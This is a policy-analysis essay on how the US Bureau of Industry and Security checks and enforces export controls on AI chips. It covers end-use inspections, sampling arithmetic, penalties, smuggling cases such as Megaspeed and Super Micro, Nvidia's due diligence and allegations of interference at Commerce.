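The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) gives the best public description of the process. To check the order for 500 servers in Johor, for example, an export compliance specialist at BIS would have to pick the shipment out of millions of shipping records, perhaps because the reseller was new or an intelligence report mentioned it, and get approval for a check. The specialist would then ask the exporter for the invoice,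 waybill and license, and notify the Malaysian government or the company of the visit.

An export control officer, a BIS official posted at a US embassy or consulate, usually makes the visit. The officer looks for the servers, collects evidence and writes a trip report with a recommended rating. The specialist enters the result in BIS's case system, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

| Rating | What it means | What BIS staff should do next |
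|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The company is using the goods as the license and the rules allow | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion | Put the company on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for instance because the company did not cooperate or nobody could find it | Put the company on the watch list and consider it for the public Unverified List |

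Sellers may still ship to a company on the Unverified List, but they cannot use a license exception, and they must get a signed statement from the buyer before shipping goods that need no license. The watch list is weaker because BIS uses it to flag parties to license applications for closer review. It therefore does little when no license is needed, as was usually the case for AI chips going to Malaysia before November 2026.

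A favorable rating covers only the company the officer visited. In a 2025 review of firearms exports that also describes end-use checks in general, GAO gives the example of a visit to a freight forwarder, which might confirm that the forwarder passes goods on properly but not establish where they ended up. If an officer visited only the reseller in the Johor order, BIS could close the check as favorable without an officer having seen any of the servers.

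BIS's guidance allows 14 days from the request to carry out a pre-license check and 60 days for a post-shipment verification. GAO found that pre-license checks for firearms took an average of 159 days from opening the file to closing it, and post-shipment verifications took 91. Those averages include the paperwork after the visit. BIS's case system has no field for the date of the visit, so managers cannot readily tell whether a delay comes from officers carrying out the check late or from supervisors taking too long with the paperwork.

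### Who makes the visits?

Export control officers carried out about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,620. BIS had 11 officer positions at the start of that year. If all 11 were filled and BIS added none during the year, each officer averaged about 147 checks, or three a week, on top of meeting foreign officials and explaining US rules to local companies. BIS has since expanded its enforcement staff abroad.

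Where BIS has no export control officer nearby, it sends pairs of special agents from the United States for about two weeks at a time. According to GAO, these trips generally happen between May and September, once BIS has its annual budget. Because the agents schedule visits weeks ahead, they rarely make pre-license checks. As of October 2024, most of Africa and the Western Hemisphere had no export control officer. This gap matters more for chips now that BIS requires licenses to export them to Brazil, unless it has since posted an officer there.

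BIS sometimes asks diplomats to carry out inspections in place of its export control officers, including Commerce Department officers whose main job is to promote American exports. GAO thought the two roles could conflict, since an officer may introduce an American seller to a distributor and later have to judge whether that distributor is honest. The export control officers have fewer conflicts but get little preparation. None of the four whom GAO interviewed had overlapped with a predecessor, and their handbook dated from 2016, six years before the AI chip controls.

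### One export in ten thousand

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers China and Hong Kong. The auditors took all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved in fiscal years 2020 through 2024 from its case system and compared them with raw export data. The last column below is calculated by division.

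| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks approved | About one check per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 exports |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 exports |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 exports |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 exports |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 exports |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 exports |

The 2024 rate is 174 ÷ 1,786,369, or 0.0097 percent, which is about one export in 10,000. This figure has limited value because the total includes every kind of export. BIS rightly objected to a similar comparison in the May audit because most US exports are outside its authority and some, such as farm products, do not call for a national security check.

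The rate is also of very little use for judging checks on AI chips. From October 2022 BIS normally refused licenses to send powerful AI chips to China, so there were few legal shipments to check. Smuggled chips travel through other countries, and any that appear in American records are listed as exports to places like Malaysia or Singapore. BIS's total of 1,840 checks worldwide does not separate AI chips from other goods, so nobody outside the government can calculate a rate for AI chips alone.

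How well BIS picks its targets matters more than the average. Suppose that 500 of the 1.79 million exports in 2024 were diverted. If BIS had chosen its 174 checks at random, it could have expected to find about one diverted shipment every 20 years. Doubling the number of inspectors would shorten that to ten years. But suppose that specialists could narrow the field to 5,000 suspicious shipments that included half of the diverted ones. Then one in 20 checks would find a diverted shipment, and the same 174 checks would find about nine a year.

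The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open, some of them after years. For 23 of them, nobody had made the visit. The goods in those 23 cases were worth $1.75 million, and their description is redacted in the public version of the audit. The other 76 checks had stayed open past BIS's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. Under those deadlines, a specialist has ten days to send a supervisor a favorable result and five days to send any other.

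Because of some of these delays, specialists had not put Chinese parties with bad results on the watch list in 13 cases, and in 5 they had not opened an investigative lead. A company left off the list could have applied for another license without triggering the extra review.

BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system sends no reminders, so a supervisor has to open each file to see whether it is overdue. BIS told the auditors that it would not add reminders because it plans to replace the whole system. (A shared calendar would have prevented much of this.)

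BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations: to monitor each check until it is closed, and to report regularly on open checks to the head of enforcement. It disputed the finding that it had not taken "adequate action" on China, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. Its objection to the wording is reasonable, but end-use checks are the only part of BIS's work that routinely sends officials to see the goods. The failure to notice the 23 missed visits is also more worrying than the missed visits themselves.

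### How does BIS choose what to check?

The May audit gives the best evidence on targeting. It concerns Russia and Belarus, but the work resembles the search for smuggled chips. BIS was denying licenses for sensitive goods to both countries, so its specialists were looking for shipments to other countries that someone might send on to Russia or Belarus.

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS conducted 2,988 end-use checks, of which 676 related mainly to Russia or Belarus. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who had selected those 676, and most did not know about BIS's written priorities for choosing checks or did not use them. One specialist looked at shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back up to five years. A five-year-old shipment may still be worth checking if it was a machine tool bolted to a factory floor, but a smuggler can move a rack of servers within days.

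None of the specialists had done a risk assessment for their region or recorded why they chose one shipment over another. They searched several export databases by hand and copied results into spreadsheets, because BIS's software could not flag shipments that matched known warning signs. A senior BIS official compared the job to "finding a needle in a haystack." Some new employees lacked the clearance to search certain databases and worked from spreadsheets colleagues had made for them.

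The 676 checks produced 544 favorable ratings, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS argued that the checks worked because almost 20 percent of the results (132 of 676) were not favorable. But officers found signs of a violation in only 38 checks (5.6 percent) and could not reach a conclusion in 94 (13.9 percent).

Even so, 5.6 percent is probably much better than random selection would have achieved, so the specialists' methods must have had some value. But the specialists did not record which warning signs led to the 38 unfavorable results, so BIS cannot easily tell which methods worked and which results were luck. With those records, it could look for the useful signs more often.

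The auditors also tested the follow-up by examining 157 of the checks, including all of those with bad results. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that:

- 111 of the 157 files in the case system lacked shipping documents or other evidence, and for seven checks the specialists could not produce even the trip report
- 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks had not led to an investigative lead
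- 15 of the 94 unverified checks involved parties that were missing from the watch list, and staff added 19 others only after the auditors asked about them
- the slowest addition to the watch list came 706 days after BIS had closed the check

A 2020 audit had found several of the same problems. BIS responded with guides that explained how to enter data but gave little help with choosing which shipments to inspect.

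BIS rejected one of the new recommendations, to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. It feared that an arbitrary number would push officers to rush their visits. A quota could well do that, since officers can raise their count by visiting easy companies. But BIS could estimate the need without setting a quota, and it has not published an estimate even though it is asking Congress for 40 more enforcement officials abroad.

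### What can a visit to a data center show?

AI servers are easier to inspect than most controlled goods because they are large, use a lot of power and normally stay in one rack for years. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but expensive and intrusive. They propose that the company hand over a floor plan, receiving logs and a list of serial numbers before the visit. Inspectors would then compare a random sample of chips with the list, take photographs that record the time and place, and confirm that the machines run. They would also look for tampered labels, since prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants staged dummy servers for an inspection.

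A random sample is enough because missing chips are hard to hide from one. Suppose that 10 percent of the 4,000 chips in Johor have gone, and the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the full list. Each one has a 90 percent chance of belonging to a chip that is still there. The chance that all 30 are there is:

0.9^30 ≈ 0.042

So the chance that the inspector finds at least one gap is 1 − 0.042, or about 96 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

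| Share of chips missing | 10 checked | 30 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5 percent | 40% | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 percent | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The number of chips at a site hardly affects these figures. If 10 percent of 40,000 chips were missing, a sample of 30 would still reveal at least one missing chip about 96 percent of the time, so a huge data center takes little more work to check than a medium one. But a small share of a huge site's chips is still a lot of chips. An operator that sold 400 of its 40,000 chips would pass a 30-chip inspection about three times out of four.

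The inspector has to choose the numbers from the list and then look for those chips. Reading 30 labels in the hall would only show that 30 chips are present, no matter how many others were missing. Checking 30 chips from all over the hall is also a much stronger test than opening four servers and reading all 32 chips inside, because smugglers are likely to take whole servers. If a tenth of the servers are missing, an inspector who checks four has only a 34 percent chance of finding a gap (1 − 0.9^4).

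Good fakes would also weaken the test. If the operator has replaced the missing 10 percent with dummies and the inspector recognizes only half of them, the effect is the same as if 5 percent were missing. The chance that checking 30 chips reveals a problem then falls from 96 to 79 percent.

A missing chip does not prove a crime, because chips also break and get replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, 18 of the 4,000 chips in Johor would be replaced within a year. An inspector who sampled 30 chips from a year-old list would have about a 13 percent chance of picking at least one that had been replaced. The operator should be able to account for such chips with repair records.

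All of this depends on a reliable list of chips, which BIS's shipping records rarely provide. An operator that supplies the list can leave out the chips it has sold. The server builder is a better source, since it has less to hide and probably keeps serial numbers for its warranties. Without any list, an inspector can still catch a crude fraud. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a building with no room for the expected number of chips is strong evidence of a violation.

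Even a perfect inspection covers only one day, and it cannot show who is using the chips over the network unless the inspector also sees the customer accounts.

Inspecting every large data center would still be manageable. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects. Sending two inspectors to each for two days a year would take 468 working days, or about two or three people's work including travel. Many of these projects are unfinished or contain few AI chips, so the actual workload would be smaller. This makes large data centers a much better target for inspection than individual shipments, although a visit will reveal that servers never arrived only if the inspector knew to expect them.

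### Who lets the inspector in?

BIS officers have no police powers in countries such as Malaysia. They can inspect a site only if the company lets them in, and the host government usually has to agree to the visit too. Advance notice gives a company time to find its paperwork, but it also lets a dishonest company stage what the officers will see.

BIS has some leverage over governments that block checks. In October 2022 it announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List. This policy may help explain why the number of checks in China and Hong Kong nearly quadrupled in fiscal 2023.

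In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that BIS had opened an investigation in 2024 into possible export violations involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The statement does not give the rating of the check or say how many chips the agents saw.

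The visit does not seem to have stopped Megaspeed from getting more chips. Bloomberg found that the company imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia had cut it off (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). BIS did not add Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List until November 2026, 17 months after the visit. Until then, BIS had given other sellers no public notice that anything was wrong.

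Megaspeed says it cooperated with the US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would be much more convincing if the firm checked the chips against serial numbers from Nvidia and the server builders rather than from Megaspeed.

### Singapore and Taiwan

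Singapore's authorities described the cooperation less positively. They said on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in their own 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Both accounts could be true, because American agents can take local police on a visit without sharing the evidence that prompted it.

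Singapore needs that evidence because it has to build cases under its own law. Its government has said that it is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export rules, although it expects companies to respect the ones that apply to them. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they lied to suppliers about the destination of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. A fraud charge can work against a reseller that signed a false end-use statement, but it would be harder to use against one that never had to make any statement.

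After BIS announced the November 2026 rule, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

Taiwan's authorities have a different advantage because many of the chips and servers are first shipped from there. Taiwan runs its own permit system for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Servers that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia are missing from American export filings, but they pass through Taiwanese customs. If Taiwan shared its customs records, BIS could fill one of the largest gaps in its data.

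It is unclear how many officers Singapore, Taiwan or Malaysia has assigned to AI chips. None of them needs a large force to inspect data centers, but finding a few servers among the containers in a busy port is much harder.

### What can Malaysia enforce?

Malaysia doesn't require a license to import AI chips, but Teoh reports that since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American ones out of the country. A smuggler won't apply for the permit and will describe the servers as something else. To catch the smuggler, customs officers would have to know that a company had received the servers and notice that it no longer had them, but Malaysia keeps no complete record of who received what.

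Malaysian data centers also do not have to disclose their users to the government. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia collects some customer information from its cloud partners and limits their Chinese business to 49 percent, so it may know more about the tenants than the Malaysian regulator does.

Malaysia's response to the Megaspeed affair changed within days. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips brought into Malaysia had left again. It added that its visits to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant were regular monitoring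 and did not mean the company had been cleared. On 19 November, Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that customs and other enforcement agencies would help review shipments.

Malaysia has since told the operators of its 117 approved projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven companies on the Entity List. That order is fairly easy to enforce because it concerns named companies and a limited number of buildings, but it doesn't cover new companies that operate as Megaspeed did and haven't been listed.

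On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's AI chips. He told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips," according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia would enforce export laws but would not accept conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing there.

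The request is sensible, but BIS may not have a complete list, because it has neither a license nor an export filing for many of the earlier shipments. It will have the names for new sales, either from license applications or from the reports on buyers with American parents. It would then have to decide how much confidential information to share with a government that also wants Chinese investment.

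Malaysia could get much of the information without American help by requiring importers to register AI servers and report when they move or sell them. Its inspectors would then have a list to check on site, but catching dishonest importers would require comparing that list with the sellers' records.

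## What happens when a violation is suspected?

BIS gets leads from inspections that find problems, such as an empty server hall, and from tips, inconsistent export filings, and companies that report their own mistakes. Special agents in BIS's Office of Export Enforcement then collect records and interview the people involved. The consequences are usually mild. The table shows the outcomes that BIS reported for fiscal year 2025.

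| Outcome | Who decides | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of a shipment | Agents, often with customs officers | 705 |
| Seizure of goods | Agents, often with customs officers | 232 |
| Warning letter without a penalty | BIS | 455 |
| Civil enforcement action | BIS, usually in a settlement with the company | 53 |
| Criminal conviction | Federal prosecutors bring the charges, and a court decides | 65 people and companies |
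| Ban on exporting after a conviction | BIS | 29 |

BIS sent more than eight warning letters for every civil action it completed. A letter carries no penalty, but a company that has received one will find it harder to plead ignorance the next time.

These counts cover every kind of export, so they are weak evidence about AI chips. The convictions include one case each about guns for Mexico, stolen cars, and drones that helped drug smugglers.

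### Who decides?

BIS can bring a civil case even if the company did not know it was breaking the rules. It sends the company a letter setting out the charges, and most companies settle. A company that wants to fight can go before an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision to the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. Kessler then makes the final decision within the government.

The Justice Department handles criminal cases. Its prosecutors have to prove that the defendant broke the law willfully, which is much harder than showing that a shipment lacked a license. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Kessler can't drop an indictment, but prosecutors usually depend on investigators to build the case, and many of those investigators work for him.

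### How large are the penalties?

BIS counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in calendar year 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million. Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million.

Most of the increase in civil penalties came from one company. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to a $95 million penalty for exporting software and hardware to Chinese parties on the Entity List. Without Cadence, civil penalties would have totaled about $13 million, barely more than the year before. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that BIS had already doubled its 2025 total, which a single $252 million settlement with Applied Materials was enough to do.

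In September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, that it needed a license to sell certain goods to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. According to Kharon (2026), the company worried that waiting for licenses could put $1 billion a year in business at risk. It began building some machines partly in the United States and finishing them in South Korea, reasoning that this made them foreign products. Customs law has such a rule, but the EAR do not.

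Neither settlement concerns AI chips. Cadence and Applied Materials are also easy to punish because, unlike someone who forms a company to smuggle servers, they keep good records, have plenty of money and want to go on exporting.

### Do the penalties deter anyone?

The maximum civil penalty for a violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. The fixed amount applies only to transactions worth less than about $187,000. Applied Materials paid the maximum, about $252 million, so its unlawful shipments were worth about $126 million.

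David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, considers this too low. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), he compared it with the law on arms exports, which allows fines of up to about $1.2 million for each unlawful transaction. The comparison supports his view only for small sales, because twice the value of any sale above $600,000 is already more than $1.2 million. An unlawful order for $100 million of AI servers could bring a fine of $200 million.

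The chance of getting caught probably matters more than the size of the fine. Suppose a company makes a 10 percent profit on an unlawful sale. The maximum fine is 200 percent of the sale, so the fine outweighs the profit on average if BIS catches and fully punishes more than one such sale in 20. If the profit is 50 percent, the threshold rises to one in four. Nobody knows the real odds for AI chips, and a fine is easier to ignore if it won't arrive for five years.

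Penalties also deter less when companies don't know the rules. Coastal PVA Technology, a California company, settled for more than $1.5 million after selling brushes used in chipmaking to SMIC. It had no written export policy when it made the sales, and a senior executive told BIS that the company hadn't known they were unlawful. If so, a higher maximum penalty would not have deterred it.

Peters also pointed out that enforcement brings in more than it costs. His unit had $87 million in fiscal 2025 and produced about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But revenue is a poor measure of enforcement, because an agent who spends a year stopping smugglers with no assets may collect nothing, while one who settles with a large company brings in millions, even if the smugglers did more harm.

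### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation centered on Hao Global, a company in Missouri City, near Houston. According to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), the company's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, bought Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina and sent them abroad under false descriptions. The company exported or tried to export $160 million worth of chips. Hsu and the company had pleaded guilty by the time of the announcement.

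Each stage had paperwork, including records of a purchase from a real supplier and shipping documents that looked ordinary. But the first sale took place inside the United States, so it needed no license and produced no export filing. The supplier was the only honest party known to have dealt with Hao Global before the chips left the country, and it had reason to question the purchase. The US attorney in Houston described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources." If the supplier had asked where Hao Global would install the chips, it probably wouldn't have gotten a convincing answer.

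It is unclear what first drew agents to the company. BIS took part in the investigation, but the case shows the limits of an export control system that focuses on foreign buyers. Most of the checks BIS suggests for new customers are aimed at buyers abroad, so a smuggler with an American address avoids many of them.

A smaller case in Tampa, Florida, began the same way. Prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor received $3.89 million from China, and that the group behind it exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s. A real estate company ordering data center chips is about as suspicious as the example in BIS's guidance of a small bakery ordering lasers.

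### The Super Micro indictment

In the largest case so far, prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 over servers made by Super Micro, a California company. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, was a co-founder, executive vice president and board member of the company. He denies the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant.

BIS describes the case as a conspiracy to unlawfully export $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to Dennis, however, a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers and sent $510 million worth of them on to China. The difference matters to anyone using the case to estimate the size of the smuggling trade.

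If the allegations are true, the paperwork for these sales was much better than Hao Global's. The sales involved a real manufacturer, a buyer with a long series of orders, and even an inspection, for which the defendants allegedly set out dummy servers. Super Micro's compliance staff had the best chance to doubt the buyer, because the orders ran into the billions and data centers for that many servers would need a great deal of power and space. But a compliance department is poorly placed to challenge a sale backed by a senior executive who sits on the board.

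BIS agents opened the investigation, and the FBI joined later. Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026) reports that a former law enforcement official told CBS News the agents brought in the FBI because they were "stopped up" inside the Commerce Department. BIS says its agents co-lead the investigation. Joint work with the FBI is common in large cases. The charges have not been tested at trial.

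Prosecutors brought a fourth case on 1 October 2026. They accuse the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California reseller, of sending servers worth $300 million from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, has not faced charges and denies wrongdoing. Its case may still matter more than the others because it reportedly bought $13 billion of Nvidia servers, a figure repeated in Unspinly's *Lutnick impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*.

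US authorities asked for records about Megaspeed in late 2024, and in May 2025 BIS requested a broad set of Nvidia's sales records, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Those records could show what the company had bought, but not whether it still had the servers.

Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, testified that the company became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let visiting Nvidia staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Boxed servers are normal at a site that is still under construction, so the red flag was the refusal to open them. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

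The Justice Department later took over the investigation at its own request, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which found no public charges or court filings as of 1 December. The government has cut off Megaspeed's supply of American chips by putting the company on the Entity List, but it has not shown in court that any of those chips went to China.

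### How many chips do smugglers take to China?

The criminal cases give a rough minimum for the number of chips involved. The table divides the value in each case by an assumed price of $30,000 for a chip on its own, or $50,000 for each chip in a complete server, since the server's price includes its other parts.

| Case | Value | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, servers that allegedly went on to China | $510 million | 10,200 |
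| Earthmade | $300 million | 6,000 |
| Hao Global, including attempts | $160 million | 5,300 |
| Tampa, exported chips | Counted directly | 400 |
| Total | | 21,900 |

If all $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China, the total would be about 61,700 chips. These are only the cases that prosecutors have brought. The true number would be about 110,000 if prosecutors found a fifth of the smuggled chips and about 219,000 if they found a tenth, but there is no good evidence for either share.

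The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The range is wide because such estimates have to extrapolate from the operations that reporters and investigators happen to find. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined TPP would still be about 2.2 billion, more than 180 times the limit that now applies to a foreign data center's Chinese customers.

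A reliable count of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers could change these estimates of smuggling more than any new estimation method. At $50,000 a chip, $13 billion would buy 260,000 chips. If a tenth of them went to China, that would be 26,000, more than in the four criminal cases combined. If none did, the company may have been renting them out in Southeast Asia, which was usually legal at the time.

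### What did Nvidia check?

On 2 October, Dent (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. More detail came in December, when Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions from House investigators.

Teter told them that Nvidia's review of Megaspeed had raised no red flags, even though the company had no revenue and unclear ownership, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). The lack of revenue is weak evidence, because a new cloud company has to buy servers before it can rent them out. The unclear ownership is much harder to excuse, because under the headquarters test, a seller that couldn't tell who owned Megaspeed couldn't know whether it needed a license. Nvidia may have done its review before BIS listed an unknown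 parent as a red flag in May 2025, but it could have seen the problem without that guidance.

Teter also said that no single executive had overall responsibility for export control at Nvidia, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). Many companies divide legal duties among several people in this way, and it does not show that anyone neglected them. But the warning signs about a buyer tend to reach different people, so somebody has to put them together. A salesman may know that the buyer's plans keep changing, a lawyer may have noticed the missing owner, and an engineer may have seen the boxes.

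After the Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia said Huang had made clear its compliance with export controls and its "new measures" to strengthen safeguards, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. The measures include new positions for compliance and national security oversight, and a technology to help detect smuggled chips. A Justice Department official told them that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

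### Huang's testimony

Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China through smuggling, but Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that, "regretfully," he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the smuggling happens after Nvidia has sold its chips to the companies that build servers. When Senator Andy Kim asked about the customers of cloud companies, Huang replied that "obviously they're not my customers."

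That defense is fair for most sales through other companies, but weaker for Megaspeed, because Nvidia itself had reviewed the company and Nvidia staff had visited its site.

In his opening statement, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. The EAR's definition of knowledge is broader than belief, and includes deliberate ignorance and awareness of a high probability of diversion. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto wondered whether Nvidia's conduct was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence."

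The dates could therefore matter. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. The Straits Times reports that he first became aware in 2025 that the company might be diverting them. He may have meant two different things, or the reporters may have understood him differently. If Nvidia knew of the investigation in 2024 and kept selling to Megaspeed until June 2025, it will have to explain what it did in between to resolve its doubts. An investigation does not prove guilt, but it is a strong reason to ask a customer more questions.

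Huang has admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. China has denied the spying allegations, and he testified that he did not believe them. The relationship matters here mainly because it gave Nvidia's chief executive a personal interest in a customer that his own staff had to check.

### Did senior officials hold up investigations?

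In November 2026, CBS News reported claims by former Commerce Department officials that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. In its second report, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, four people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm said dozens of investigations stalled in 2025 amid interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others.

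One source counted "50 or 60 investigations" into Nvidia chips and other companies that handled them, and said the cases were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Huang and Teter. Another official said inquiries into some high-volume exporters "just went away." Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a passage in which a former official complained that "cases died inside Commerce." Some investigators grew so frustrated that they took their cases to the FBI.

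Bloomberg reported that Teter called Kessler in the summer of 2025 to ask whether BIS had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. (Nvidia says that Teter did not know about the affair when he called.) In the following weeks, BIS staff had to send all requests about Nvidia through Kessler. The department has not said who ordered this restriction, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). According to the New York Times, Teter emailed the agents on the Megaspeed case in August and told them that Kessler had allowed him to contact them. The investigation then stopped, according to the newspaper's account, which Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*.

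A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation that he interfered in cases "completely false." The Commerce Department says it handled Megaspeed "strictly by the book."

Nearly all of these sources are anonymous, and some may have lost their jobs at the bureau or been overruled there. It is also normal for a lawyer to contact an agency that is asking for a client's records, and for an agency to route sensitive requests through one senior official. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said there was "an appearance" that Commerce was not enforcing the controls, but Hanson (2026) noted in *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* that Kennedy had presented no specific evidence that the department knowingly let chips reach China.

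Even so, the accounts give details that investigators can check: a month, an email and a change in procedure. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*).

### Too few agents, or decisions at the top?

BIS's leaders blame weak enforcement on understaffing. Peters told Congress in February that violators exploit the bureau's limited staff, and Kessler said in July that his agents had more cases than they could handle.

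A shortage of agents could explain much of what the CBS sources saw. If each of 55 chip investigations needed two agents for a year, they would take 110 agents. That is nearly half of the enforcement unit's 247 positions in 2024, which included analysts and support staff. The same agents also have to investigate shipments of aircraft parts to Iran and machine tools to Russia. Managers would have to drop or delay many cases, which would anger the agents who had worked on them.

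But a short-staffed bureau should prioritize its most important cases. Megaspeed was an obvious candidate because the case involved billions of dollars of chips, a foreign government was investigating the same company, and a site visit was already complete. CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help* reports that Singapore asked the United States for help and received little. Sending Singapore some of the records BIS had already collected would have taken little of one agent's time.

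A lack of agents also cannot explain the rule that they must go through Kessler, since the rule, if anything, added work. Someone in charge decided on it, and may have had a good reason, such as preventing different officials from giving Nvidia conflicting instructions.

The Entity List is a better test of whether staffing limits enforcement, because adding a company requires a file and the agreement of several agencies rather than a team of investigators. BIS added more than 140 parties in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. It still had staff in 2026, so the more likely explanation for the halt is that the administration was trying to keep its trade truce with China, which had also led it to suspend the Affiliates Rule. A president may reasonably make that policy choice, but it has nothing to do with how many people work at BIS.

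Megaspeed stayed off the list for 17 months after BIS agents visited it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce "had the pen" on listing the company. Investigators sometimes prefer to leave a suspect unlisted to avoid alerting it or losing its cooperation. But by June 2025 the agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive and Nvidia had stopped selling to it, so the company almost certainly knew it was under suspicion.

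Some evidence also counts against the interference theory. BIS's investigations led to 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 the year before, and its agents worked on the cases in Texas, Florida and New York. Officials who wanted to protect every company in Nvidia's supply chain probably wouldn't have let the Super Micro case reach a grand jury. The CBS sources would answer that it did so because the agents took it to the FBI. The figures can't settle this, because an indictment in 2025 often rests on work from earlier years.

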